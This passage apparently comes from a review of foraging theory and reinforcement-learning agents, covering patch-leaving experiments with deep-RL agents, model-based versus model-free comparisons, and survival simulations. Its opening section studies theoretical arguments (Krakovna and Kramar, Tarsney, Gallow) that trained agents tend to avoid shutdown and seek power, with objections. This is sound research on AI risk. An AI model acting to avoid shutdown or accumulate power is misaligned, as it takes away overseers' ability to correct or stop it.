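Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, add the effect of training. Their "training-compatible goals" are all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. Training does not constrain the values of states the agent never visited, so those values can be rearranged freely among those states. The agent then faces a new situation in which it can shut down or continue.

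Suppose that by avoiding shutdown an agent can reach n states to which it can keep returning. For any goal that favours shutdown, swapping the value of shutdown with the value of one of those states produces a goal that favours avoiding shutdown. Each of the n possible swaps produces a different goal, so at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, or 90% when n is 9.

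A state counts towards n only if the discounted number of visits to it is greater than one. If the agent first arrives after 50 steps and then stays, that number is 61 at γ = 0.99 but only 0.06 at γ = 0.9. A higher discount factor therefore lets more distant states count towards n, which strengthens the result.

Krakovna and Kramar explicitly assume that the agent learns a goal and that every goal compatible with its training is equally likely. They also assume a finite number of states and actions, no negative rewards, a high discount factor, and a new situation from which the agent can't reach any state it visited in training. Their result is about shutdown and doesn't establish that a trained agent will build up a store.

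### Objections and replies

Shuffling rewards may reveal little about any actual agent, which acts on the values it has. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* gives the example of someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values this person places on the two acts would produce a robber, but that doesn't mean only luck kept the person from being one, and listing more possible crimes doesn't make any of them more likely.

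Krakovna and Kramar's approach partly answers this objection, because training does not determine the values of unvisited states. But the assumption that all goals compatible with training are equally likely still needs evidence. A network probably generalizes to new situations in some regular way, and experiments can show how. For example, some agents that needed keys to open chests kept collecting more keys than they needed.

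The same paper also questions whether counting states is meaningful. If the single shutdown state were replaced with Dreamland, a network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep, the theorem would favour entering Dreamland as long as it was large enough. Designers could then make agents harmless by offering them a Dreamland. But if a sophisticated agent would treat all of Dreamland as little different from shutdown, the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour. The berry calculation has the same weakness, because its percentages depend on counting every level as a separate state.

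Gallow objects that acquiring resources takes time and may fail. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become one for these reasons. Gallow also considers an agent whose desires are drawn at random. In a one-off decision, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of two acts, so there is no general bias towards acquiring resources. Over a sequence of decisions, there is some bias towards acts that leave more choices for later.

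Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the original claim. Tarsney measures power by the range of probabilities an agent can give to different outcomes. If money or energy widens that range in every direction, almost any agent that cares about outcomes will prefer to have it and will accept some small risk to get it. But most real choices widen the range in some directions and narrow it in others.

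Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome's probability to one half, leaving the others at one sixth each. The first option is better for an agent that dislikes only one outcome, and the second is better for an agent that likes only one. Which option gives an agent more useful power therefore depends on its preferences.

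Tarsney concludes that the argument is most useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and much less useful for agents that face strong competitors and must give up a lot to seek power. In a foraging task where berries can't be exchanged for anything, a larger store doesn't usefully widen the agent's range of outcomes. Whether the agent should keep gathering then depends on the reward rule and on what it loses or risks by gathering in that environment.

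## A deep-learning agent measured against the marginal value theorem

The formulas give the best time to leave a known patch, but a network trained only on reward might not find it. Wispinski and colleagues tested this with deep-learning agents that had to travel between patches. On average, the agents left at about the right time for a forager that discounts future rewards, but they changed their leaving times too little as the distance between patches varied.

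### The world and the agents

The simulated world is a flat square, 32 metres on each side, with two patches at equal distances from the centre. Each patch is a half-sphere 4 metres across. As in the worked example, the yield falls by about 1% for each step the agent spends inside. Stepping out and back in does not restore it, so the agent has to cross to the other patch to get the full yield.

Each patch fades from white to black as its yield falls, and the network also receives the reward from the previous step, so it does not have to estimate the current yield by counting. The researchers made the yield visible because animals can often see how much food is left, as with apples on a tree. This makes the task easier than many natural ones. The agent still has to learn how good the rest of the environment is, which depends on the distance between patches and on its own speed.

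The agent senses its surroundings through 24 simulated laser beams that fan out in front of it. Each beam returns the type, colour and distance of the first object it hits. The agent can move, turn, look up or down, jump and crouch, all by continuous amounts, so it has to learn how to steer as well as when to leave a patch. Its network includes a recurrent layer of 256 units that carry information from one step to the next. With this memory, the agent could in principle keep track of how long its last trip took.

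Wispinski and colleagues trained the agents with maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO), a model-free algorithm that alternates between estimating how good different actions are and shifting the policy towards the better ones. They tried no other algorithm, though Fonseca and colleagues later compared three others on a similar task. They trained 12 agents, three at each of four discount factors. Each trained for 120 million steps, which took about 13 days. In each training episode, the patch distance was a random value between 5 and 12 metres. The researchers then tested every agent on 50 episodes each at 6, 8, 10 and 12 metres.

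### When the agents left

The trained agents left a patch after 121.7 steps on average, when its yield had fallen to about 30% of its starting level. Their scores fell by 5.82 points for each extra metre between patches. An agent that always stayed for 121.7 steps and travelled for the average 57.7 steps would score about 47 points in an episode.

The agents also stayed longer when the patches were farther apart, by 9.60 steps per metre, or about 58 more steps per visit at 12 metres than at 6. Their leaving rule therefore took account of travel, as Charnov's theorem requires. An agent that had learned to leave at a certain shade of grey would have stayed equally long at every distance. A later sentence in the paper states that the agents stayed longer when travel times were shorter, but this is a slip, since the statistics and the rest of the text show the opposite.

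On average, the agents stayed in a patch 15.8 steps longer than the theorem's optimum. Overstaying is expected when agents discount future rewards, and agents with γ closer to 1 overstayed less. The paper confusingly describes these agents as having "higher temporal discounting rates", which would normally mean that they gave less weight to the future, but they gave it more.

The effect of γ was also about as large as theory predicts. In the fitted line, raising γ by 0.001 reduced overstaying by about 2.8 steps. In the worked example with trips of 57.7 steps, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 shortens the best stay from 118 steps to 93, which is also about 2.8 steps per 0.001. The closeness of the match is partly luck, because the standard error of the fitted slope is more than a third of its size, but the match still supports discounting as a major cause of the overstaying.

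Wispinski and colleagues then compared each agent's leaving time with the best leaving time for its own discount factor. The average difference was 0.9 steps, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.74). They concluded that the agents approach optimal behaviour once discounting is taken into account.

### How close to optimal were they?

A non-significant result in 12 agents does not prove that the difference is zero. The standard error was 2.8 steps, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 steps early to 7 steps late, which is still fairly close given an average stay of 121.7 steps. But with 12 agents, that standard error implies a standard deviation of nearly 10 steps, so some agents clearly left too early for their discount factor and others too late.

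The average also combines opposite errors at different distances. The paper's appendix reports separate tests for each distance, with a stricter threshold for significance because there were four of them:

| Distance | Compared with the theorem | Compared with the discounted optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m | overstayed | overstayed |
| 8 m | overstayed | overstayed |
| 10 m | overstayed | no significant difference |
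| 12 m | no significant difference | understayed |

The agents adjusted to distance in the right direction, but by too little. Even after accounting for discounting, they overstayed at 6 and 8 metres and left too early at 12 metres. Testing only at the two shorter distances would therefore have led to the opposite conclusion from testing only at 12 metres.

One likely reason is that moderate errors reduce intake too little for training to fine-tune the agent's timing at each distance. The same network also had to handle every distance from 5 to 12 metres, and a compromise between them would produce errors of this kind. The agent may also remember the distance imprecisely, in which case its stays should lean towards the length that suits the average distance. Comparing the first few visits in an episode with later ones could help test this, since the distance stays the same throughout an episode.

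These errors don't look like a learned preference for taking more. An agent with that preference should overstay at every distance, but these agents left too soon when the patches were far apart. Most of their overstaying relative to the theorem was optimal under the discounted objective. The experiment couldn't have shown hoarding, because the agents earned reward on every step they spent in a patch and had no store to fill.

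Another problem with the 15.8-step figure is that Wispinski and colleagues calculated the theorem's optimum from the average reward rate each agent actually earned at each distance, whereas Charnov's theorem requires the best rate the agent could have earned. An agent that times its departures badly earns less than that best rate, which lowers the threshold for leaving and makes the calculated optimum later. The method can therefore understate overstaying and exaggerate understaying.

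As an extreme example, suppose an agent with trips of 57.7 steps stayed 300 steps in every patch. The true optimum is 91 steps, so it would overstay by 209. But its low earnings would raise the calculated optimum to 133 steps, so the reported overstaying would be only 167.

For the trained agents, the effect is probably much smaller. An agent that always stayed 121.7 steps and travelled 57.7 would have a calculated optimum of 94 steps instead of 91. It would still overstay by about 28 steps, well above the reported 15.8. The rest of the difference presumably comes from variation between visits and from averaging across different agents and distances. The discounted comparison avoids the problem because it calculates the optimum from the agent's discount factor and travel time, not its earnings. But it takes the agent's travel time as given, so if an agent wandered between patches, that would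 not count against it.

### Inside the network

Wispinski and colleagues also compared how the network decides to leave with evidence accumulation, a model neuroscientists use to explain many kinds of decision. In this model, an internal signal builds up over time, and the animal acts when the signal reaches a threshold. A forager leaves later if the signal rises more slowly or has farther to rise. Earlier theoretical work had shown that a mechanism like this can approximate the marginal value theorem's solution.

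The comparison with animals comes from *Neuronal basis of sequential foraging decisions in a patchy environment*, in which Hayden, Pearson and Platt (2011) recorded neurons in monkeys' dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain linked to monitoring reward. The monkeys repeatedly chose on a computer whether to stay in a patch with shrinking rewards. As the review *Foraging optimally in social neuroscience* describes, the neurons fired more strongly the longer a monkey stayed, until firing reached a threshold and the monkey left. Firing reached the threshold sooner on visits when the monkey left early. When the travel time was longer, firing rose more slowly and the threshold was higher, and both changes prolong the stay.

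Wispinski and colleagues looked for the same pattern in an artificial network by analysing 3,790 patch visits by one trained agent. They sorted the visits at each distance into four equal groups, from earliest to latest departure. The patch's yield fell exactly the same way on every visit, so differences in leaving time had to come from something else, such as the agent's internal state.

In one example unit of the recurrent layer, activity rose faster on visits that ended sooner. This relationship was statistically significant at every step from the 5th to the 23rd after the agent entered the patch. A principal component (a weighted combination of units that tend to vary together) that accounted for about 14% of the variation in the layer showed a similar pattern. Activity in the monkey neurons also rose faster when the monkey left sooner.

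When patches were farther apart, the network's activity rose through a larger range between entry and exit, as if the threshold were higher, but the speed of the rise did not change significantly. In the monkeys, both changed. Wispinski and colleagues interpret this difference as another way of adjusting the same basic mechanism. That is possible, but the network also failed to reproduce one of the main findings in the monkeys.

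Even the similarities are weaker than they first appear. In the example unit, the correlation between the speed of the rise and the departure group was −0.12 on the 20th step. This was highly significant because there were so many visits, but it accounts for less than 2% of the variation. A simple threshold model would predict the same activity at departure in every group, but the component's activity differed between all the groups except the two latest. The researchers also chose the component partly because it showed several of the effects found in monkeys. They report consistent results in several other agents, but an analysis that chose its units in advance would be more convincing.

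The agent they analysed may not be typical. It had a different set of laser beams, which covered all directions. The researchers say this change made no substantial difference to behaviour, but the agent seems to have moved between patches considerably more often than the 12 agents in the main experiment. It made about 32 visits per episode, or one every 114 steps, while the average stay and trip for those 12 agents add up to 179 steps.

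None of this shows that the rising activity causes the agent to leave. The activity might instead reflect, for example, the agent's movement towards the edge of the patch. Researchers could test this by changing the activity of those units during a visit and seeing whether the agent leaves earlier or later, which is much easier in a software agent than in a monkey. Wispinski and colleagues caution that neither their agents nor animals necessarily use evidence accumulation.

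The interpretation of the monkey recordings is also unsettled. *Revisiting foraging approaches in neuroscience* notes that some neurons in the same region track the value of offers the animal has already turned down, so activity there does not always drive a decision. Ramakrishnan, Hayden and Platt (2019), in *Local field potentials in dorsal anterior cingulate sulcus reflect rewards*, found that the region's local field potentials (electrical signals from many cells at once) reflected reward but not travel time. Sutlief, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-reset interval timing drives patch foraging decisions through neural state transitions*, link the decision to leave to interval timing in the dorsomedial striatum, a deeper region. The agent's network therefore resembles one of several competing accounts of how animals make this decision.

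### Overstaying in animals and people

The agents' behaviour has closer parallels in animals than their network activity does. In *Reward maximization assessed using a sequential patch depletion task*, Gancarz, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested 1,794 rats, which could drink from either of two water sources. The amount of water shrank with each drink, and switching sources restored it after a delay of 0 to 24 seconds. The rats stayed longer when the delay was longer, but adjusted too little. They overstayed at delays of 0 and 6 seconds, were close to optimal at 12, and tended to leave too early at longer delays. According to one sentence in the paper, the rats stayed too briefly at short delays, but the paper's other results contradict this.

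People also avoid extremes when deciding how long to stay in a patch. In *Human foraging strategies flexibly adapt to resource distribution and time constraints* (Simonelli, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2025), 34 people played a video game in which an astronaut collected coins from boxes in four areas. Each area had five boxes, which held from eight coins down to four in rich areas and from five down to one in poor areas. Charnov's theorem assumes unlimited time, but each round lasted only 25 or 50 seconds, so the researchers used a decision tree to work out the best strategy. When a round mixed rich and poor areas, players opened too many boxes if they started in a poor area and too few if they started in a rich one. The best strategy was often to empty a rich area or leave a poor one after a single box, but players tended towards something in between.

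Overstaying is common but not universal. *Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils* reports that only the humans overstayed, even though the researchers had warned them that trying to find every reward would lower their total. Their answers after the experiment and their training results suggested that they had understood the task, so some people evidently overstay even when they know it is a poor strategy.

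Researchers have proposed several explanations for overstaying, and three of them could also apply to trained agents: discounting, variability in choices and learning about the environment.

Discounting is the best-supported explanation in the agents, because their designers set the discount factor and could check its effect, whereas researchers have to infer an animal's discounting from its behaviour. *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* found that rats stayed about two trials longer than the theorem recommends. A model with quasi-hyperbolic discounting, in which any delay sharply reduces a reward's value and further delay reduces it more gradually, could explain this. But in the much larger experiment by Gancarz and colleagues, standard measures of discounting were only weakly related to how far rats departed from the best strategy, suggesting that discounting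 is not the whole explanation.

Human foraging presents a similar puzzle. Wispinski and colleagues point out that people in computerised tasks stay in patches longer than the theorem predicts, and that accounting for discounting or attitudes to risk reduces the discrepancy. Yet mushroom gatherers in the wild leave at about the time the theorem predicts without any discounting. If people discount future rewards heavily in the laboratory, it isn't clear why they don't seem to when gathering mushrooms.

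The second explanation is that overstaying compensates for variation in leaving times, since no forager leaves at exactly the same point on every visit. Leaving too early usually reduces intake more than leaving too late by the same amount. In the worked example with trips of 57.7 steps, always leaving 40 steps before the optimum reduces intake by about 8%, compared with about 4% for always leaving 40 steps after it. A forager that can't control its timing precisely should therefore aim to leave a little late. If half its visits are 40 steps shorter than it intends and half are 40 steps longer, its best average stay is 104 steps instead of 91. It would appear to overstay by 13 steps even though it was doing as well as its imprecise timing allowed.

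This may also apply to the trained agents, which sample each action from a probability distribution set by the network, and whose stays varied in length. The discounted optimum that Wispinski and colleagues calculated assumes that every stay is the same length. An agent with variable stays should leave somewhat later than that optimum, so the overstaying at 6 and 8 metres would be a smaller error and the understaying at 12 metres a larger one. Unlike an animal with a fixed amount of noise in its nervous system, though, an agent might learn to time its departures more precisely with further training.

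The third explanation is that foragers overstay because they are still learning about their surroundings. Webb, Steffan and colleagues (2024), in *Foraging Under Uncertainty Follows the Marginal Value Theorem with Bayesian Updating*, trained mice to run between two sources of sugar water whose output fell at different rates. The mice overstayed most when the output fell quickly. They behaved as if following the theorem but underestimating how fast the patches ran down. A model that allowed for such errors predicted visit length better than the standard theorem did, though it had more freedom to fit the data. The mice also stayed longer when the recent timing of rewards made a patch look better than it was.

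If learning is the cause, overstaying should decline with experience, but the evidence is mixed. As players in the astronaut game practised, they collected more coins and opened fewer boxes in the first area they visited, which Simonelli and colleagues interpret as a decline in overstaying. But the players were also getting faster at finding boxes, and in several conditions they opened too few boxes in the first area on average, so correcting overstaying can't explain the whole change. In *BitterBuster*, another virtual foraging game, the average effective reward rate rose from 0.078 in the first round to 0.117 in the third, so people became more efficient, but the cause is unclear.

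A 2025 experiment with rats found the opposite trend. *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* reports that the optimal stay was 89 seconds when travel times were short and 147 seconds when they were long. The rats' first visits were close to the optimal length or shorter, but their visits grew longer during the session, in some conditions reaching nearly twice the optimum. Learning about the patches should have brought them closer to the optimum. The mice in Webb and colleagues' experiment made shorter visits as a session went on, possibly because they were tired or no longer thirsty, so changes during a session don't necessarily reflect learning.

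With trained agents, researchers can test these explanations separately. Wispinski and colleagues suggest using average-reward learning, which would remove discounting. If the agents still overstayed, researchers could reduce the randomness in the agents' actions to see how much of the remaining delay came from variable timing. They could also tell the agents the distance between patches at the start of each episode. If the agents then adjusted fully to distance, the errors at 6, 8 and 12 metres would have come from uncertainty about how far they had to travel.

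## Which learning algorithms find the leaving rule

Wispinski and colleagues used a single algorithm. Other researchers have compared several, mainly to find out whether an agent leaves patches at better times if it can predict how its environment will change. Prediction probably speeds up learning, but in simple environments an agent can find roughly the right leaving time without it.

### Learners that track the average reward

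The simplest learner has Charnov's comparison built in and only has to learn the average reward rate. In *Learning the opportunity cost of time in a patch-foraging task* (Constantino and Daw, 2015), a learner of this kind explained people's individual choices better than temporal-difference learning, a standard model-free method in which an agent learns how much future reward to expect in each situation. This result is about how people learn and doesn't establish which method would gather more reward.

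Shuvaev and colleagues replaced the usual table of situations with a small neural network. Its input was the last 20 rewards and the latest action, and its output was a preference for staying or switching, along with an estimate of future reward. Because the input included recent rewards, the network could adjust its leaving decisions to a new starting reward without any change to its weights. A model-free network can therefore behave much as if it had a model of its environment, and Shuvaev and colleagues argue that the distinction between model-free and model-based agents is unnecessary. But the task was easy. The network had only two actions, so it did not have to navigate to a patch, and the training procedure calculated the running average for it.

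### DreamerV2 against PPO and R2D2

Fonseca and colleagues set a harder task, in which the agent had to learn from images and steer itself. They adapted Commons Harvest, an apple-collecting game, into a flat world with two patches. They used four maps, with the patches 3, 5, 7 or 9 squares apart, and the agent could move one square per step. A fresh patch gave about 30 points per step. This yield fell by 1% with each step the agent spent inside, and the patch darkened as the yield fell. Each training episode lasted 1,500 steps on a randomly chosen map.

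The model-based agent, DreamerV2, improves its policy using sequences of events it simulates. The other two algorithms were model-free. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learns from what its current policy has just done, and R2D2 also replays stored experience from earlier policies. Fonseca and colleagues trained each algorithm three times for 1.5 million steps, or 1,000 episodes, and tested the saved policies on 25 episodes per map.

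The benchmark was the theorem's optimum, with the distance between patches as the travel time, which gives optimal stays of 24, 30, 35 and 40 steps on the four maps. DreamerV2 came close, with the optimum within a quartile of its median stay on at least three maps, though the agent also tended to overstay on at least three.

PPO stayed in patches far too long on every map. Its average stay was longest where the patches were closest together, which is where it should have left soonest. It also wandered between patches, while DreamerV2 took fairly direct routes. R2D2 showed no sign of learning, so Fonseca and colleagues left it out of the tests.

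DreamerV2 scored higher than PPO on every map, and both scored less when the patches were farther apart. Fonseca and colleagues interpret DreamerV2's lower scores at longer distances as a sign that it had learned the cost of switching, but longer trips would also lower the score of an agent that always left after the same number of steps. The leaving times are much better evidence of whether DreamerV2 had learned this cost.

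### Did prediction make the difference?

Fonseca and colleagues conclude that the ability to anticipate, and not reward maximisation alone, produces good leaving decisions. A plausible mechanism is that DreamerV2 could simulate leaving a patch, arriving at a fresh one and receiving the high reward there, because its simulated sequences lasted 15 steps and the trips took only 3 to 9. If this explains DreamerV2's success, its advantage should shrink when trips take longer than 15 steps.

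However, the experiment can't separate the effect of prediction from the effect of limited training. The model-free agents that Wispinski and colleagues built trained for 80 times as many steps, and on average they left within about a step of their discounted optimum. Their task was different, and their network received the previous reward as an input, which PPO's did not. Even so, their results show that a model-free agent can learn to leave at about the right time. The difference that Fonseca and colleagues found is better described as a difference in how much the agents learned from 1,000 episodes.

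A short training period is a particular problem here because leaving a patch at the wrong time reduces intake so little. Staying twice as long as the optimum would lower long-run intake by about 5% on the closest map and 8% on the farthest. An agent still learning to steer can gain much more by finding a direct route.

The researchers didn't tune any of the algorithms' settings, and some look unsuitable for the task. PPO limited corrections to its estimates of future reward to 10. If its discount factor was 0.99, a common choice, arriving at a fresh patch was worth between 2,100 and 2,400 points, and the limit could have made values that large very slow to learn. R2D2 (Recurrent Replay Distributed DQN) relies on collecting experience from many copies of the environment at once, but here it had only two parallel workers.

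DreamerV2's settings are also puzzling. Fonseca and colleagues say that it used a tanh transformation of reward, which turns any large number into almost exactly 1. The patch's yield takes 230 steps to fall from 30 to 3, and the tanh of 3 is 0.995. If the function acted on the raw rewards, the transformed reward would have barely changed over those steps. The best stay would then have been about 250 to 270 steps without discounting, and longer with it. DreamerV2 left far earlier, so the researchers presumably scaled the rewards down first, but they don't mention doing so.

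The agents had different discount factors, and Fonseca and colleagues' benchmark ignores discounting. On these maps, though, DreamerV2's discount factor of 0.995 lengthens the best stay by at most two steps, and a factor of 0.99 lengthens it by about three. Fonseca and colleagues do not give PPO's discount factor, but unless it was much lower, discounting does not explain PPO's long stays.

Wandering may be part of that explanation. The benchmark uses the distance on the map, but the best stay depends on how long the agent takes to travel. If PPO took 30 steps to cover nine squares, its best stay would be 69 steps instead of 40. Some of its apparent overstaying could then be a sensible response to its poor steering. But wandering can't explain why PPO stayed longest on the map with the closest patches, because it wandered more when the patches were farther apart.

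For testing, Fonseca and colleagues kept the policy with the highest return in any single training episode. The best possible score is about 17% higher on the closest map than on the farthest, so this method favours policies that did well on the closest map. That may help explain why DreamerV2 was nearest to the theorem there, although it evidently didn't improve PPO's timing. They seem to have tested only one saved policy per algorithm. If so, the 25 episodes per map can't show whether another training run would produce the same behaviour. They also tested the policies on the same maps they used for training.

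Fonseca and colleagues also examined DreamerV2's predictions. Starting from one image, it could simulate 50 steps in which the patch darkened realistically and the layout stayed correct. Its internal states grouped according to the distance between patches and how depleted the patches were. DreamerV2 had evidently learned the facts it needed to time its departures. But a model-free network such as PPO's might learn them too, and the researchers didn't examine PPO's network in the same way.

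To compare the agents fairly, researchers would give them all the same inputs and reward scale, tune them with equal effort, and train them until their scores levelled off. They would then test several independently trained copies of each agent, including on distances not used in training, and compare each copy's leaving times with the optimum for its own discount factor and actual travel time. To isolate the effect of prediction, they could also train versions of DreamerV2 that simulate only two steps ahead, fewer than any trip takes. If those versions learned to leave just as well, simulating trips would not be the reason for DreamerV2's success.

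### When an agent needs to know more than the average

In principle, an agent in this kind of world has little need to predict. It can see the current yield, and if every patch is fresh when it arrives, the theorem requires only one threshold per map. The agent should leave when the yield has fallen to about 79% of its starting level on the map where patches are closest together, and to about 67% on the map where they are farthest apart.

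Slow refilling makes the problem harder. In *Optimal Foraging by Learning the World Model*, Zeraati, Oña Jodar and colleagues (2025) studied a forager that visits three patches in a fixed order. In one version, the three patches have reward chances of 70%, 100% and 30% when full. Each reward multiplies the current patch's chance by 0.9, while the other two patches gradually recover. Zeraati and colleagues calculated the policy with the highest average reward and compared it with Charnov's rule and with the best single threshold for all three patches.

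The optimal policy had the largest advantage when patches took much longer to refill than the forager took to travel between them. It adjusted its threshold to the state of all three patches. In one example, Charnov's rule almost skipped the poorest patch, while the optimal policy spent more time there. Slow refilling could also matter for the DreamerV2 and PPO results, because Fonseca and colleagues don't specify how quickly their patches refilled. If a patch was still partly depleted when the agent returned, their benchmark was wrong.

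Zeraati and colleagues conclude that optimal foraging in natural environments requires model-based strategies. This goes beyond their calculations, in which the forager knew the environment from the start and did no learning. The optimal policy depends on the condition of every patch, but a model-free agent with a good memory could also track this. An environment where patches refill slowly would be a good setting for a new comparison between DreamerV2 and PPO, since prediction would help more there.

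### Inferring how rich a patch is

Prediction can also help when an agent can't see how much food a patch contains. In *Resource depletion accelerates rate learning but not composition learning in patch foraging*, Kilpatrick and El Hady (2026) simulated rich and poor patches in which food appears at random times. Rich patches initially yield four items per unit of time and poor patches yield one. Each item found lowers the rate by 0.25, so rich patches hold 16 items and poor patches hold four. Travel between patches takes five units of time.

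One of the agents infers which of two kinds of patch it is in. It is given how finds deplete each kind, but has to estimate the rates at which they initially yield food. After each find, and during each gap without food, it updates the probability that the current patch is rich. It leaves when the expected yield falls below its running estimate of average intake.

The other agent learns from reward alone. It chooses a waiting time from a fixed list and leaves the patch once it has gone that long without finding anything. It then records its intake rate for the visit, and over many visits it increasingly favours the waiting times that gave the highest rates.

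Kilpatrick and El Hady measured intake as a percentage of what a forager would get if it knew each patch's type on arrival:

| Agent or rule | Intake |
|---|---|
| Agent that learns a waiting time from reward alone | 74–80% |
| Best fixed waiting time | about 89% |
| Best rule based on number of finds and time since the last one | 95.3% |
| Agent that infers patch richness | 95–96% |

The inferring agent gathers about 20 percentage points more than the agent that learns from reward alone, but only about half a point more than the best rule that uses just the number of finds and the time since the last one. An agent following that rule waits only a short time for another item after each of the first few finds, but about ten times as long after the fifth. A poor patch holds only four items, so a fifth find proves that the patch is rich. The rule uses this fact without explicitly representing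 patch types.

About six of the 20 points come from restricting the reward-only agent to fixed waiting times, a limit that training can't remove. The rest come from its failure to settle on the best fixed waiting time. A deep network with memory could in principle learn the more flexible rule. The inferring agent also had a large advantage because its designers gave it the correct structure of the environment, whereas DreamerV2 had to learn its model from images. The 20-point gap therefore reflects good prior knowledge at least as much as inference.

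The inferring agent also has an advantage when travel becomes longer or shorter. An agent that keeps the fixed waiting time or fixed number of finds that was best for the old travel time loses more than a tenth of the attainable intake. The inferring agent's beliefs about the patches remain correct, so it only has to update its estimate of the average intake.

### Counting finds or timing gaps

Whether a forager should count its finds or time the gaps between them depends on how much the patches differ. Suppose every patch starts at 2.5 items per unit of time and holds ten items. With the same depletion and travel time as before, the best rule is to leave after the eighth find, however long the gaps are.

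The same rule would fail in a world with both rich and poor patches, because a forager that waited for eight finds would never leave a patch that held four. It does better to leave after a long enough gap without a find.

Kilpatrick and El Hady kept the average starting rate at 2.5 items per unit of time and varied the difference between rich and poor patches. Timing became better than counting when the starting rates were more than 24.1% above and below the average, or about 3.1 for rich patches and 1.9 for poor ones. The best counting rule fell from 99.9% of the ideal intake in uniform patches to 27% at the largest difference they tried. The best fixed waiting time stayed near 89% throughout.

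Researchers can test what a forager has learned by measuring how finding food changes the length of its visit to a patch. In uniform patches, a find should shorten the rest of the visit because less food remains. When patches vary by more than about a quarter, a find should lengthen the visit because it suggests that the patch is rich. Researchers could run the same test on a trained network by changing how much the patches vary while keeping their average richness the same.

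### When the agent's model is wrong

A wrong model can also make an agent perform worse. Kilpatrick and El Hady gave the inferring agent false beliefs about how quickly patches run down and prevented it from learning the true rate. It still gathered more than an agent using the best fixed waiting time if its belief was between 22% too low and 47% too high. It would beat the flexible rule only over a much narrower range, because that rule reaches 95.3% in their results and the inferring agent peaked at 96.3% in this test. They nevertheless describe the wider range as beating every rule based on gaps.

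When the agent overestimated depletion, it left too early, and its intake fell gradually as the error grew. Its intake collapsed suddenly once it underestimated depletion by enough, because it still estimated that the patch was worth using after the patch had emptied, so its condition for leaving was never met. An agent with a bad model can therefore stay far too long without any learned preference for taking more.

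Accounting for uncertainty about the current patch's type mattered more than accounting for uncertainty about the depletion rate. When the agent replaced its range of beliefs about the depletion rate with a single best estimate, it lost 0.3 percentage points. When it also committed to its best guess about whether the patch was rich or poor, it lost another 8.8 points and did worse than the best fixed waiting time. The depletion rate is the same everywhere, so the agent can refine its estimate over many visits. But it has to judge each new patch's type from scratch, and a wrong guess immediately leads to a badly timed departure.

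Agents with more accurate models don't always gather more food, either. In another simulation, patches held between 5 and 15 items and came in up to 11 types. An agent that considered only the richest and poorest types gathered up to 4% more than one that considered them all, because it decided sooner. This advantage disappeared when the richest patches held seven times as much as the poorest. The agent with the less accurate model could gather more because neither agent used the best possible leaving rule for its model.

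An agent may also overstay because it values information. Kilpatrick and El Hady simulated uniform patches of ten items with an unknown starting rate. An agent that maximised intake typically left after 3.5 units of time when travel took 0.5 units, and after 8.2 when travel took 4. An agent that left only once it was confident about the patch's richness stayed about 31 units in both cases and emptied nearly every patch. Reinforcement-learning agents that receive a bonus for exploring could overstay for the same reason. But when the agent already knew the starting rates and was trying to learn what share of patches were rich, it left rich patches early because it could learn more by visiting new ones.

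## Agents in simulated worlds with hunger, thirst and predators

In the patch experiments, agents earned reward for food, so more food was always better. An animal eats to stay alive and gains little from another meal once it is full. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) built a simulated world closer to the animal's situation, where agents earned reward for maintaining their health, food, water and energy. The agents learned to explore, remember where food was and return for more. The published results don't establish whether they kept more than they could use, and the design gave them little opportunity to do so.

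### ForageWorld

The world, called ForageWorld, is a grid of 96 × 96 squares based on Craftax, a survival game for testing reinforcement-learning agents. The agent sees only the 9 × 11 squares around it, about 1% of the world. Its food is cows, which appear at fixed points and wander. Eating them empties an area for a while, so the agent has to move on and come back later. Lakes never run dry. Predators occasionally appear near food and chase the agent when they can see it.

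The agent also receives readings of its health, food, drink and energy. Starvation and extreme thirst lower its health, and it dies when health reaches zero. Energy recovers only through sleep, and a sleeping agent can't move. After each death the agent starts again in a newly generated world, so it can't memorise where food and water are.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained their agents with PPO, a model-free algorithm. Agents trained with PPO had stayed in patches far too long in Fonseca and colleagues' study, but these agents were trained for 3 billion steps, 2,000 times as many as in that study. Their network also had a recurrent layer of 512 units as memory. Agents without this layer often got stuck walking in small loops and died much sooner. The researchers also trained the standard version of the network to estimate the agent's position relative to its starting point.

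### What the reward pays for

The reward at each step is

0.1 × [1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5)]

The sign function gives 1 for positive numbers, −1 for negative numbers and 0 for zero. The threshold of 5 is about half the maximum for each level.

| Levels above 5 | Levels below 5 | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.1 |
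| 1 | 3 | −0.1 |
| 0 | 4 | −0.3 |

A level of exactly 5 costs the agent 0.1 per step, half as much as a level below 5.

The agent's reward stays positive when one or even two of the four levels are below the threshold, although Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that it is positive only when all four are above it. An agent that completely neglected one need could still collect 60% of the maximum reward, as long as it survived.

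The agent regularly has to let its energy fall below half the maximum, because it can't sleep until then. While its energy is that low, it earns at most 0.3 per step, so even a perfect agent couldn't earn 0.5 on every step. The trained agents slept about 26% of the time.

Once food is above the threshold, having more doesn't directly increase the reward, because sign(food − 5) is 1 whether the food level is 6 or 9. Extra food helps only by delaying the drop to 5. As an invented example, suppose the agent loses one unit of food every 30 steps and the next cow is 95 steps away. An agent that sets out with nine units still has six when it arrives, so it loses no reward. One that sets out with six units has five after 30 steps, four after 60 and three after 90, so it loses 10 points of reward along the way.

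The three extra units therefore add 10 points, about a fifth of the 47.5 the agent could earn over those 95 steps. A tenth unit would add nothing on this trip unless the cow had wandered off.

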